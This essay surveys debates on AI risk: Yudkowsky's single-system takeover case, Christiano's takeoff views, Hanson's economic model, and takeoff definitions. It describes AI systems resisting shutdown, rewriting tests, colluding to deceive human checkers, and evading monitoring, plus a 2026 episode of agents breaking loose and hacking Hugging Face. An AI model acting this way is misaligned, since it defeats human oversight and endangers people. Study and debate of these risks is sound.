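# Positions on AI risk: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and gradual disempowerment

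## The dispute and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) may surpass people at nearly all work, including running companies, fighting wars and designing better AI. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about who or what would then decide the future, and about whether humans could still correct a mistake.

Four positions have shaped the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the first AI system well beyond human ability to determine the outcome, and he thinks people would get no second try. Robin Hanson expects no single actor to determine it, because ability would spread through a competitive economy of many firms and machines. Paul Christiano expects weaker AI systems to arrive before stronger ones and give people some warning, but he thinks AI may still take over. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors describe a future without a takeover, in which companies, states and culture slowly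 stop depending on people, who therefore lose control over them.

### The people

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which still listed him on its board in May 2026. MIRI's short biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that presents their case about AI risk to general readers.

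Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He then helped pioneer prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, his recent subjects include AI risk, the worldwide fall in fertility, and the "cultural drift" he thinks is causing it.

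Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) note in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that his main job is now leading the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. He was also head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the danger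 significantly.

### The terms

A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes a catastrophe, by which steps, and why nobody stops it. In an interview reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, Soares briefly describes one in which a capable AI develops objectives that conflict with human interests, evades oversight, and acquires the resources to operate on its own. The culprit can also be human, such as a general who stages a coup with perfectly obedient AI soldiers.

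*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. The general's soldiers are not misaligned, at least from his point of view, but a programming agent is misaligned if it is scored on passing tests and learns to rewrite them. Christiano's worry starts from this kind of case. Developers now train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned it. Such training could produce goals that are only correlated with high reward. An agent with such goals might find it useful to gather resources, weaken human control and hide what it has done. Most misalignment is far milder, and an agent that cheats on a test and does nothing else is not a threat to anyone.

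The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, with no rival able to check it. A world government with a monopoly of force would be a singleton, as would an AI system that had disarmed every state. Under this definition, a singleton could govern well or badly.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one project or system to overpower all others. Its holder might use it to create a singleton, but may decline to. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, though historians can argue over whether that lead was decisive. An AI system that could disable every rival's weapons and data centres in an afternoon would be a clearer example.

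*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI systems match a laboratory's engineers in 2028 and far surpass the best people in every field by 2030, takeoff lasts two years. The length of takeoff is separate from its starting date. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of one week, or human-level AI next year and a takeoff of thirty years.

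*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The event and the date vary by speaker, and so do the assumptions about what people do in the meantime. Christiano alone supplied three figures in the autumn of 2026 that are easy to confuse:

- In September he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were "all-things-considered" numbers, so they allow for whatever companies and governments may do. He added that they express his subjective belief and do not come from a precise model.
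- In lectures that November he put an AI takeover at about a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That figure rests on a condition, and the summary of the lectures attaches no deadline to it.
- The same month he gave one chance in three that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that estimate from their interview. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at almost everything. The estimate concerns what a system could do, so it is not a p(doom) at all.

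Soares puts the probability of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%. This estimate is not directly comparable with Christiano's 15%, because it concerns a worse event over a longer period. Christiano thinks that most people *could* die after a permanent loss of control, which is weaker than saying that they would.

### Three meanings of "fast"

Much of the argument over AI takeoff has been about whether it will be fast, and the word has carried at least three meanings.

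One of them is a jump in ability: a system appears that can do something slightly weaker systems could not do even in part. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, paraphrases Yudkowsky as comparing this to the nuclear bomb, which had no "slightly worse nuke" before it. The opposite is a *continuous takeoff*, in which slightly weaker systems always come first. Christiano gave this idea a measurable form in 2018. He predicted that world output would double within some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise precede a two-year one. World output now grows nearly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. If Christiano is right, the world would go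 through several years of growth with no precedent in modern history before output first doubled within a single year.

Whether a change counts as a jump depends on what one measures. Alexander illustrates this on Yudkowsky's behalf with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the rate of improvement is the same. Economic output is also an awkward measure because regulators can keep a capable system off the market, and so out of the growth figures.

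"Fast" can also mean short calendar time. A takeoff without any jump can be over quickly. For example, an AI workforce whose research output doubled every month would improve smoothly, yet after a year it would be producing about 4,000 times as much. People often call Christiano's 2018 position "slow takeoff", which has misled many readers, because a four-year doubling followed directly by a one-year doubling satisfies his definition, and the two together take only five years. Astral Codex Ten records that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

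Christiano's statement of September 2026 describes an even faster process. Once AI systems do all the research that goes into better AI, each improvement in training and algorithms produces more and better automated researchers, who then find the next improvement. But ideas get harder to find, and experiments need computing power, which is harder to multiply than software. Christiano calls the evidence on the balance "very uncertain", but he thinks the loop may be strong enough to overcome these limits. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers call this runaway progress an intelligence explosion.

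Finally, "fast" can mean that one project pulls far ahead of the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether this would happen. Hanson thinks an economy can grow very fast without it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of emulated human brains, the economy doubles about every month, but no single firm or mind pulls far ahead of the others. Astral Codex Ten understates the speed he thinks is possible when it presents him as a gradualist who expected change over decades or centuries, as in the Industrial Revolution.

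Calendar speed does affect the gap between projects. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. If ability doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as able as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as able. This calculation assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader's work, but copying may be easy. Christiano told Patel that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Otherwise, China could steal the superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. In that case, a very fast takeoff might leave two powers evenly matched, with neither able to slow down.

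Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate popularized the word *foom* for a takeoff that is fast in all these ways. It happens within days or weeks, inside one system, because that system improves itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a somewhat wider range, from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

The choice of meaning affects what people should prepare for. Astral Codex Ten describes two scenarios. In a slow takeoff, people see the danger coming, test AI systems somewhat below human level, and involve governments, though nobody fully controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, they get little warning, alignment has to work without trial and error, and whoever builds the first system controls the process. The three meanings don't have to go together as they do in these scenarios. For example, a smooth takeoff that lasts eight months and involves five companies fits neither. It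 would give plenty of warning but leave almost no time to pass a law in response.

### From 2008 to 2025

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued the matter at length in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and they debated it again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Christiano published "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018 and "What Failure Looks Like" in 2019. He and Yudkowsky held a long series of conversations in late 2021, recorded in blog posts and chat logs. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", and Christiano replied with his own list, "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human ability.) "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Kulveit and others, appeared in January 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out on 16 September that year.

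### AI in late 2026

Companies are now trying to build the kind of system that the four positions describe. The newest models as of November 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #195* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months; Christiano's guess ranges from several months to several years. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to its amended share-offering document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*. Loss of control is also no longer purely hypothetical. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and in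 July started hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Christiano argues in his November lectures that this episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

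## Takeover by a single AI system

Yudkowsky expects the first AI system far beyond human ability to kill everyone, unless people learn much more about controlling such systems before they build one. He gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) and, with Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The list is long and loosely ordered, and the book makes many of its points through parables, but the argument comes down to five premises:

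1. People can build AI far more capable than any human, and companies are trying to.
2. Current training methods do not let the makers of such a system choose its goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Such a system could defeat humanity.
5. Nobody could undo the first serious failure, so nobody could learn from it.

Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence is possible. He says people could probably build it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would accept a system that could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, so long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He thinks current methods will not meet even that standard.

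Yudkowsky is very confident about this. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) recalls Yudkowsky telling a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99%.

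Such figures are justified only if every premise is very likely. If somebody does build the system, each of the other four premises needs a probability of nearly 99%, given the ones before it, for all four to hold with 95% probability. At 70% each, the probability that all four hold is only 24%. An objection can therefore lower the overall probability a great deal without refuting any premise, and someone who accepts several objections in part may still end up quite worried. Alexander's own p(doom) is below 25%.

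Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

### Building far-superhuman AI

Yudkowsky's first example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He concludes that machines can exceed both human ability and human learning speed. In principle, one bit of unpredictable information can rule out half of the possibilities, so thirty bits could pick out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones, which is far less evidence than people need.

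The book adds that some AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence, that AI may soon automate AI research, and that no law of physics prevents silicon chips from matching brains.

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that superintelligence may not be far off even if it requires a new kind of AI. He is answering a popular objection that language models can never reach superintelligence, so it is too distant to worry about. The Transformer dates from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022, and models that reason at length before answering from 2024. If another advance of that size is needed, it may not take long.

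Recent results also make it harder to dismiss language models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. Kraus had called it arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. In the book, solving it is an early sign of the fictional AI Sable's abilities, before Sable takes over the world. Proving one theorem with a human collaborator is still far from exceeding everyone at nearly everything.

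### Choosing its goals

Engineers build a language model by arranging billions of numbers into a mathematical structure and running a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs score well. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the numbers and work out what the system will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

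They use "goal" to mean an outcome that a system steers towards, whether or not the system has emotions. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense, because it defends its pieces, sets traps and wins. They expect training to produce systems with goals because training rewards success, and steering towards an outcome is a good way to succeed.

Their main evidence that an AI won't want what its makers intended is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but it gave them hunger, lust and a craving for status. These drives used to lead to children fairly reliably, but people can now satisfy them in ways that don't, such as eating ice cream or having sex with contraception.

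The book applies this to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat with it happily around the clock. With a small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the humans and replaces them. In another version, strings of nonsense set off its detector for good chats more strongly than any real chat, and it spends eternity receiving them. It might also come to prefer angry partners, for no reason anyone could have predicted, much as peacocks evolved enormous tails.

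The more technical reason in *AGI Ruin* is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, which lower a system's score whatever its goal. But a system with the wrong goal can score perfectly if that goal produces the same behaviour during training as the intended one. Yudkowsky therefore expects ability to carry over to new situations better than good goals do. Human feedback adds another problem, because raters make predictable mistakes, and a system that learned exactly what they approve of would learn to exploit those mistakes.

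The evolutionary analogy is the weakest part of this case. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for their AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and make changes.

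Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection in 2022, answering that evolution is the only process anyone has seen produce general intelligence, so people should not dismiss it. But evolution is a single case, and the difference that Barnett and colleagues describe is real. Upbringing is not entirely reassuring either, since many people raised to condemn adultery have affairs.

Barnett and colleagues also say that nothing could falsify the theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AIs as evidence for it but hardly count good behaviour against it. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are rare and resemble human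 misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as very weak evidence of friendly goals because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone.

This criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence from chatbots is largely fair, but it doesn't show that the theory is untestable. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its weights and change them reliably, they would show that the premise is false without anyone building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky warns, however, that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

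Much therefore depends on whether developers can detect the dangerous faults. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite its title. According to *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, does not expect failure if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. Yudkowsky's argument is about the faults they can't detect. A system that understands its situation could behave well during testing because testers reward good behaviour.

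### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals. Money, computing power and staying switched on would help a system trying to cure cancer as well as one trying to make paperclips. Yudkowsky's usual example is that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose an AI assistant values a finished report at 1 and everything else at 0. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off before it finishes, so the expected value is 0.9. If it disables the switch, the expected value is 1. It will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

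The designers might try to fix this by adding a reward for accepting shutdown. If the reward is less than 1, the assistant still does better by disabling the switch. If it is more than 1, the assistant does best by getting itself switched off immediately. The assistant is indifferent only if the reward exactly equals the value of carrying on, and that value changes whenever the chance of finishing the report changes. MIRI looked for a general formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown, but did not find one.

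Developers could instead train the system to make an exception for shutdown. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a system that already does arithmetic correctly to answer 555 for 222 + 222. The exception may hold on the training examples, but he expects it to fail on problems very unlike them.

This argument assumes an agent with a goal, and Hanson doubts that capable AI systems naturally turn into agents. His objection has become less persuasive, because companies now build agents deliberately, since they are useful and customers pay for them. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as meeting a Friday deadline, has reason to stay switched on until then. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown (their work is on the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*).

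A better objection is that instrumental convergence identifies only one of several reasons for action. The assistant in the example has no other values. If it also cared about obeying its owners, or expected them to catch it, disabling the switch could be the worse choice. This premise therefore depends heavily on the previous one, because developers who can choose a system's goals well enough can give it reasons to accept shutdown that outweigh its reasons to resist.

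### Defeating humanity

In Yudkowsky's standard example of how an AI could defeat humanity, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a minimum, because he expects a superintelligence to think of something better.

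Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which method an AI would use to take over. *AGI Ruin* compares humans to someone from the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics nobody had discovered. Their book also argues that an AI would have an advantage because chips switch far faster than neurons fire and software is easy to copy. It compares humans fighting such an AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

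Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Sable has to steal its own weights, run an unmonitored copy of itself, get into biological laboratories and start a pandemic, and people could make each of these steps harder. Companies could tighten their security. Cheap language models could constantly read a stronger system's memory, outputs and emails for signs of a plot. Even a superintelligence might need a long time to invent self-copying microscopic factories, because it would have to wait for the results of experiments.

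Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would run simulations, learn more from existing data, design with wide safety margins, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up progress, but doubts that it would be enough for a system only moderately better than people. His doubt seems reasonable, because the premise is much more plausible for an AI that far surpasses humanity as a whole than for the first system to surpass a good scientist, and the weaker system will probably come first.

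Some critics also say that an AI that killed everyone would not survive, because nobody would be left to run the power grid and the chip factories. But an AI could gain influence, let people spend a few decades building robots and chips, and attack when it no longer needed them.

### One critical try

Developers can test weak AI systems as often as they like and learn from every mistake. At some point they will run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong, which Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". They couldn't learn from a failure there, because they would be dead. He thinks most of the danger comes from not being able to try again, and he expects people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

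Yudkowsky thinks testing weaker systems helps less than it seems to, because some faults appear only in strong ones. A system cannot seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding. Developers could stage that situation for a weaker model and train it to behave, but he expects the training to fail in a superintelligence that thinks very differently. The book compares the problem to a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it to repair it.

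Yudkowsky also doesn't think the leading company can just decline to take the risk. He guessed in 2022 that two years after one project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A careful company in the lead would therefore need what he calls a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. His illustration is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. An AI system able to do that could also do terrible harm, so even a careful company would have to run a dangerous system. He and Soares now want governments to halt the research by treaty instead.

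Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between AI that is too weak to matter and AI that could kill everyone. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time between these extremes, where people can find and fix problems, as developers did when they made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Christiano also expects weaker systems to reveal many of the problems first.

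This weakens the premise without removing it, because however smoothly ability grows, some system will be the first that could win. Still, gradual progress makes that system more similar to the last one people tested safely, so those tests are more informative about it. The book's supplement replies with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves: how slowly the dragons grow hardly matters if the adult dragons all decide to roast their owners. But the story assumes that the owners learn nothing useful while the dragons are young.

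Kraus thinks the best hope is to use AI to do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to help and still safe enough to use.

He also criticizes the book for assuming that society will fail to notice or respond to the danger. In the book's scenario, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. A real attack in 2026 gives some support to both sides. Investigators established that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but by then the agents had already reached other companies' computers.

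### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for foom rests on self-improvement, which has four steps:

1. An AI becomes good enough at designing AI to improve its own design.
2. The improved system is a better designer.
3. It finds improvements that the earlier version missed.
4. The process repeats, and each round is either smaller than the last or larger.

An AI that redesigns itself improves its own engineering ability as well as its tools, whereas human engineers improve their tools while their brains stay much the same.

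Simple arithmetic shows why the last step matters so much. Suppose each unit of improvement makes *k* further units possible. A first gain of 1 then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*), which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At 1.1, the first fifty rounds add up to more than 1,100. A small difference in *k* therefore separates a useful upgrade from an explosion, much as it does in a nuclear reactor.

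In practice, *k* would not stay fixed, because ideas get harder to find while automated researchers multiply. Bostrom expressed this balance as a ratio, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Hanson opened his collected debate with Yudkowsky and colleagues by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools. Such loops are common in an economy, and they don't usually end with one firm owning everything.

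AI companies may soon find out how strong the loop is. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Many people had just shortened their timelines after a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Mowshowitz thought some were overreacting.

Most of the argument holds without self-improvement. The premises about goals and instrumental convergence don't depend on it, and human researchers could in principle build far-superhuman AI themselves. But self-improvement is a main reason to expect one system to leave all the others behind within days. Without such a lead, other AI systems of similar strength would exist, and people would have more time to study them and prepare defences. It would then be less certain that AI could defeat humanity, or that humanity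 would get only one critical try.

### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects a jump in AI capabilities even without self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent but that a different kind of AI will. He thinks human intelligence relies on a fairly simple method that nobody has discovered yet.

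Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning method repeated across its surface. Yet people with this brain design have invented farming, science and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. They can also learn industrial design or work out how to steer an unfamiliar robot without researchers first having to upgrade the human brain. Byrnes expects the new AI to do the same.

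He attaches numbers to this:

- Training it from scratch to human level might take about one gaming GPU and a couple of weeks.
- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the forecast AI-2027.
- On the calendar, going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most, and possibly less than a week.
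- The whole development is probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes explains the second figure, the surprising one, by how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but naturally limits how capable they can become. The new kind would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player was hard, but getting it far beyond that level took little extra work. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the long run of efficiency gains in language models came from features that brain-like AI would not share, such as their reliance on huge amounts of data.

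If he is right, most current safety plans address the wrong problem. Tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, so watching the big data centres would achieve little. There might be no weaker version in public use to serve as a warning. The sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that without a conceptual breakthrough such an AI would be ruthless and not even slightly nice.

One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he gives examples of simple ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. A language model has since helped to prove it, although Byrnes expected language models to remain everyday research tools.

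In the comments, one critic gives about a 3% chance to the classic scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group gets there. Byrnes allows up to two years for this transition, so the estimate doesn't cover everything he predicts. The critic gives about 10% to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and 20% to such a jump at any time before AI becomes wildly superhuman.

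The critic also thinks the enormous investment in AI is evidence against Byrnes's view, by about two to one, because people who expected gradual progress predicted the investment and people who expected foom did not. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's confidence in the view from 50% to 33%, but someone who started at 90% would still be at 82%.

### One system or many

This argument also applies to several AI systems, although people usually describe it as takeover by a single AI. It requires only that the systems act together against people, or at least that they don't protect people from the other systems.

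In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Suppose an AI that secretly wants staples designs a machine, and people ask a second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check it. The designer could commit to giving the checker half the universe in return for approval. If the two AIs can read each other's code well enough to trust the deal, both gain by deceiving the humans. Humans can't join such deals because they can't verify the AIs' commitments.

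Kraus thinks billions of capable AI agents might instead get in the way of any agent that tried to take over. For that to work, alignment only has to be good enough to prevent widespread collusion. This is a serious objection, but it again depends on how well developers can choose their AIs' goals.

The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence about cooperation among AI agents. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. In *Import AI 471* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes agents that worked as a swarm and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group, and he worries that AI systems coordinate better and faster than people do. However, these agents all came from one company, and about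 500 did not join the attack. Rival companies' systems might find it much harder to trust each other.

Soares recounts the incident in *One Year Closer* and also wrote about it in a New York Times editorial in August 2026. According to Against Moloch's summary, the editorial explains why the incident is a big deal.

### Hanson's count of rare assumptions

In 2023 Hanson put the probability of the foom scenario at "much less than one percent". He argued that it requires too many unlikely assumptions. An AI has to find a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method allowed. The method has to work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working over many orders of magnitude. The AI has to become an agent, and its goals have to change radically as it grows. Its owners, who test and monitor it because it is valuable, have to fail to notice all this. Hanson thinks very large single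 advances are rare, as are technologies that improve almost everything and powerful secrets that stay inside one project for long, and that the combination is rarer still.

Multiplying such assumptions quickly lowers the combined probability. Five independent ones at 30% each come to about a quarter of one percent. But some of Hanson's assumptions are unnecessary. The AI's goals may be wrong from the start, so they need not change as it grows, and it need not become an agent by accident, since companies now make agents on purpose. The assumptions are also not independent, because a method that improves general ability would help with many tasks at once. OpenAI did not stop its own agents before they attacked Hugging Face, which counts against relying on owners to notice and step in.

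Alexander thinks it is hard to choose honest odds for the timing of superhuman AI without leaving at least a 5 to 10% chance of the worst case within a decade. He is responding to sceptics who could push the danger a century away by multiplying the chances that such AI arrives late, spreads slowly and takes a long time to overtake people.

These replies support the general case for AI takeover more than the case for foom. Hanson's strongest point is about how much progress comes in large jumps, and whether such an advance would stay inside one project long enough to matter. Arguments about misaligned goals and careless owners don't address that point.

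## Change spread across the whole economy

Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that machines could end up doing nearly all the work, and he expects rapid change once they can. But he thinks this change will spread across a whole economy of competing firms, with no system strong enough to overpower the rest. The main danger is then the familiar problem of workers and managers serving themselves at their employer's expense.

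### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted simple growth curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three kinds of economy, based on hunting, farming and industry, matched the estimates well. Each grew at a fairly steady rate until a much faster one overtook it. He later gave rough figures for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

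| Growth mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |

The hunting figures are the least reliable. They actually describe population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people. The 15-year doubling time for industry is on the fast side, since it implies growth of about 4.7% a year, while world output now grows by nearly 3%.

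If the next jump is as large as the last two, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to between three months (a 60-fold speed-up) and three weeks (250-fold). An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year, which would take 60 years if it doubled every 15. Hanson's forecasts have varied more than this. He suggested doubling times of days in 1998, a week to a month in IEEE Spectrum, and "every few months or faster" in *AI Risk Again*, his 2023 restatement.

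Each earlier switch took less time than the old economy took to double, so Hanson expects the next one to be short. He estimates about five years in *Flexible Law Wins* and roughly a decade in *AI Risk Again*.

Hanson thinks AI is a long way off, which helps explain why people mistake him for a gradualist. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. In 2023 he still placed the transition somewhere in the next few centuries. But he expects very fast change once it begins. If the transition resembles the Industrial Revolution, he calculates, output will begin to double every year within three years of the first visible break from trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. An earlier start would also fit his data, because the industrial economy has already doubled more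 times than the hunting or farming economies did, so the next growth mode could be overdue.

Two past jumps are very little evidence about a third. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, doubts that such trends are the right kind of evidence at all. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, people would work out what the bomb does, not check how long economic transitions usually take. Shapira thinks they should reason about superintelligence in the same way. Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira had only appealed to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating the rates. That's a fair complaint, but the lack of a better estimate doesn't make one based on two jumps reliable.

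The past is also less reassuring about concentration than Hanson suggests. He says that in earlier transitions large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. But industry began among a few million people in Britain, their way of life took over most of the planet, and few hunter-gatherers are left. In Hanson's favour, this took centuries, and other countries copied British industry and soon competed with it. An AI economy that spread by copying would fit his argument much better than one that spread by conquest.

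### Workers made in factories

Hanson explains in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* why AI could cause the next jump. Factories can double the stock of machines and equipment within weeks or months. But a second factory is useless without a second workforce, and people take about twenty years to raise and train, so economies today grow mainly through innovation. Machines that could replace almost all human workers would remove this limit, because factories could make the workers too.

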